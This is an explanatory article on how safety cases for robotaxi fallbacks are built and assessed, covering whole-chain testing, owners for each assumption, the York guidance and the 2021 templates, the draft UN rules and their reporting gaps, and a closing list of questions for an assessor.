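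Separate tests of each stage have to reproduce the conditions that the earlier stages leave behind. Brake tests with a full battery don't show that a car can stop when its battery is failing. Whole-chain tests create these conditions automatically, so they can expose a connection that nobody thought to include in a separate test.

The stage with the fewest trials also limits the result for the whole chain. Suppose the software passes 30,000 simulated runs, but the company has held only 50 retrieval drills, all successful. The evidence is still consistent with the chain failing about 6% of the time, because all the failures could be in retrieval. Another 30,000 simulations wouldn't lower that figure, but 50 more successful drills would roughly halve it.

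A retrieval rate that is accurate overall can still be far too high for some conditions. If 5% of fallbacks happen during city-wide power cuts, a rate of 0.95 could mean that crews reach 99% of cars in time on ordinary days but only 20% during a power cut. In the table's example, the whole chain would then succeed about 93% of the time on ordinary days and 19% during a power cut. The safety case should give both figures.

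### An owner for every assumption

The main claim in a robotaxi's safety case might be that, in at least 99% of cases where a fault or event calls for a fallback, the car reaches the specified safe state and stays in it until somebody takes charge. Each stage in the chain needs its own supporting claim. These claims depend on assumptions about the environment, and each assumption needs evidence, a named owner and a sign that would show it has become false.

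| Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes can slow the car at 6 m/s² on the roads it uses. | Head of braking | Track stops with worn tyres, full loads and wet surfaces | Ordinary stops take longer than the model predicts. |
| The car's position relative to the lane edge is right to within 40 cm. | Mapping manager | Monthly surveys of sample streets | Cameras detect a lane line that is not on the map. |
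| The hazard lights last 30 minutes without the main battery. | Electrical lead | Timed tests with old batteries in the cold | A backup battery loses capacity. |
| An operator accepts each stop within 2 minutes. | Operations manager | Drills with hundreds of requests at once | Answer times rise in the evening. |
| A recovery worker arrives within 30 minutes. | Manager of the towing contract | Unannounced drills at rush hour | The contractor cuts its night crew. |

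The owner also needs the authority to act. If the contractor halves its night crew, the manager of the towing contract must be able to suspend the night service that evening. Otherwise the service will continue even though one of the safety case's assumptions is false.

Unwritten assumptions are harder to manage. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, use a notation in which any claim asserted without justification becomes an assumption. A reviewer can find these by going through a safety case line by line and marking every claim that has neither evidence nor a supporting argument beneath it. Each marked claim then needs an owner or a better argument.

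### York's guidance and the 2021 templates

A safety case for a fallback can start from published patterns, which supply the structure of the argument and leave the details to the writer. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, University of York, 2022) begins with the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides this into two claims, that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside that context, whether a person has taken over as planned or the system has strayed there.

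The guidance has a separate stage for operation outside the operating context. The developer has to show that the system detects the boundary, assure the transitions across it, define and validate a "minimum risk strategy", and demonstrate that the system satisfies that strategy. This stage covers a robotaxi that drives into unexpected fog. But a robotaxi whose camera breaks on a clear day may still be within its operating context, so its fallback belongs in an earlier stage, on hazardous failures. The writer of the safety case has to connect the two stages, especially as both fallbacks may use the same brakes, operators and tow trucks.

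Hawkins and colleagues cover only work done before deployment, focus on a single system, and assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". These limits are reasonable for a guide to development, but a safety case that follows only this guidance could miss problems that arise with a fleet in service, such as hundreds of robotaxis competing for the same operators during a power cut.

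York has also published web guidance on choosing the response itself. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining safe system response to changes* sensibly notes that handing control back to an operator may be safest after some changes and unsafe after others. Its "Practical guidance" section contains only the words "To be determined".

Bloomfield and colleagues provide five templates, for requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a machine-learning component, and later changes to the system. The monitor template has a section on recovery actions and three "guards", which check the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. None of the five templates is specifically about the recovery action or the people and equipment that carry it out. Writers of a safety case will have to develop that part of the argument themselves, in at least as much detail as the part about detecting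 the problem.

The templates are most useful for their treatment of *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Suppose a company claims that its cars leave the traffic lane in 97% of motorway fallbacks. Fleet records showing that 20 of the last 100 fallbacks ended in the lane would be a rebutting defeater, because they give a reason to think the claim is false. If all the company's trials took place in daylight, that would be an undercutting defeater, because the claim may still be true at night but the trials give little reason to believe it.

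The two call for different responses. In one case the company has to improve the car or lower its claim, and in the other it has to run trials at night. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. An engineer from outside the project would be a good choice for this, since the people who built the fallback are already convinced that it works.

### Safety cases and audits under the UN rules

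The UN rules centre approval on the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the January 2026 draft, reports that a manufacturer's safety case must show, through claims, arguments and evidence, that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures for controlling risk from development until after deployment, with periodic internal and external audits.

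An audit examines the company rather than the car, which is the subject of the safety case. For the towing assumption, an auditor could check that the company has a procedure for reviewing its safety case whenever a contractor changes. But the safety case has to show that the current contractor's crews arrive on time, and even a company with excellent procedures can have too few tow trucks for that.

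Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, but according to Sidley, the draft sets no objective and quantitative performance requirements. Its benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", which gives some guidance on braking for a pedestrian but less on what should happen after the car stops. A careful driver whose car breaks down can get out, put up a warning triangle and help the passengers away from the traffic. A manufacturer that takes the comparison seriously will have to say who does these things when the car has no driver.

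The value of a safety case also depends on who reads it. In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually investigates defects after the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a manufacturer's "unreviewed" statement about itself. This is a serious risk for fallbacks, because an outsider can't see the trials a company left out of its safety case.

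According to GlobalAutoRegs, in September 2026 Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. An assessor should therefore list the requirements that apply to the fallback and write the missing checks before looking at the manufacturer's evidence. Otherwise the assessor may check only what the manufacturer chose to present.

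### Reporting after approval

In-service reports can show whether a safety case still holds once thousands of cars are on the road. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that monitoring should give early warning when a system no longer behaves as it did when it passed its assessment, for example after a software update.

The draft UN rules require manufacturers to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodically report longer-term trends. Two proposals for the accompanying guidance, both listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would add useful details for fallbacks. One covers lost redundancy and hardware failures that compromise the car's ability to drive, and the other covers remote intervention that departs from the description in the safety case. An authority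 could then learn that a backup brake circuit was failing, or that operators were improvising, before anyone was hurt.

The cars must also record data, but the recordings may be too short to show how a fallback ended. A May 2026 amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs sets the recording period for images at 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after an event. If such a recording had been centred on the impact in the Cruise crash, it would have ended 1.8 seconds before the car's final stop. Investigators would need the operators' records and the emergency crew's account to learn what happened next.

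The draft's most important omission is that manufacturers would not have to report a stop in an unsafe place, as SAE pointed out in its April 2026 paper. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE also noted that the draft did not require manufacturers to report conflicts with other road users during the manoeuvre, as long as the car reached its mitigated risk condition. A car could stop just past a blind bend after forcing a motorcyclist to swerve, and the manufacturer would still have no failed fallback to report.

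The June vote does not appear to have closed this gap. In July, experts revising the guidance removed provisions about the chosen stopping place. They agreed to use the next phase to work on cases where that place might have contributed to a collision while the car was still stopped. In September, Britain still listed reporting after a stop as an open question. The group responsible for the next phase has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

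The revised guidance would instead count it as a failure if the car does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. Whether a stop counts as a failure would then depend on the wording of the safety case. Suppose two companies' cars both stop in a motorway lane after a camera fails. If one company's safety case specifies a stop on the shoulder and the other's specifies only a stop in the lane, only the first company would have to report a failure, so it would have the worse record despite setting the higher standard.

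A manufacturer would presumably still have to report a collision with the stopped car, but collisions are a small part of the evidence. At the invented rate used earlier, 0.0001 collisions a minute in a traffic lane, a 10-minute stop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision. An authority that receives only collision reports would miss about 999 of every 1,000 such dangerous stops.

SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that a car that leaves its design conditions must aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not it has a person who could take over. But an authority would struggle to tell whether cars achieve that aim without reports of where they stop. Until the rules change, an assessor can ask the manufacturer to report the position of every stop as a condition of accepting its safety case, if national law allows it.

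### Questions for an assessor

The order matters, because each answer depends on the ones before it. A success rate, for instance, means nothing until somebody has defined success.

1. **What must be true of the world after the fallback, and for how long?** "The vehicle has stopped" is not enough.
2. **Which events should start the fallback, and which of them could the system fail to detect?** Ask for the tests with frozen and misleading sensor readings as well as missing ones.
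3. **What will the system do in each case, and what happens if one of its beliefs is wrong?** The answer should include the worst injury that a single undetected error could cause.
4. **When does it become too late to start?** A car that is already too close to an obstacle has no safe stop left.
5. **What equipment, services and people carry the action out?** Check whether the event that starts the fallback could also disable them.
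6. **What observation would show that the action had failed?** It should not come from the same sensor or record that led the system to act, and the system needs a response for when the observation is missing.
7. **Who resolves the situation, and how many cases can they handle at once?** Ask for the figures from the worst hour, not the average day.
8. **Who owns each assumption?** Pick one, telephone the owner and ask what they would do if it became false tonight.
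9. **How many independent trials covered the whole chain, and who chose the conditions?** Ask to see the failed trials and the ones that the company excluded.
10. **What will the operator report once the system is in use, and which result would make it suspend the service?** The operator should commit to a number before it starts, when it has no bad results to explain away.
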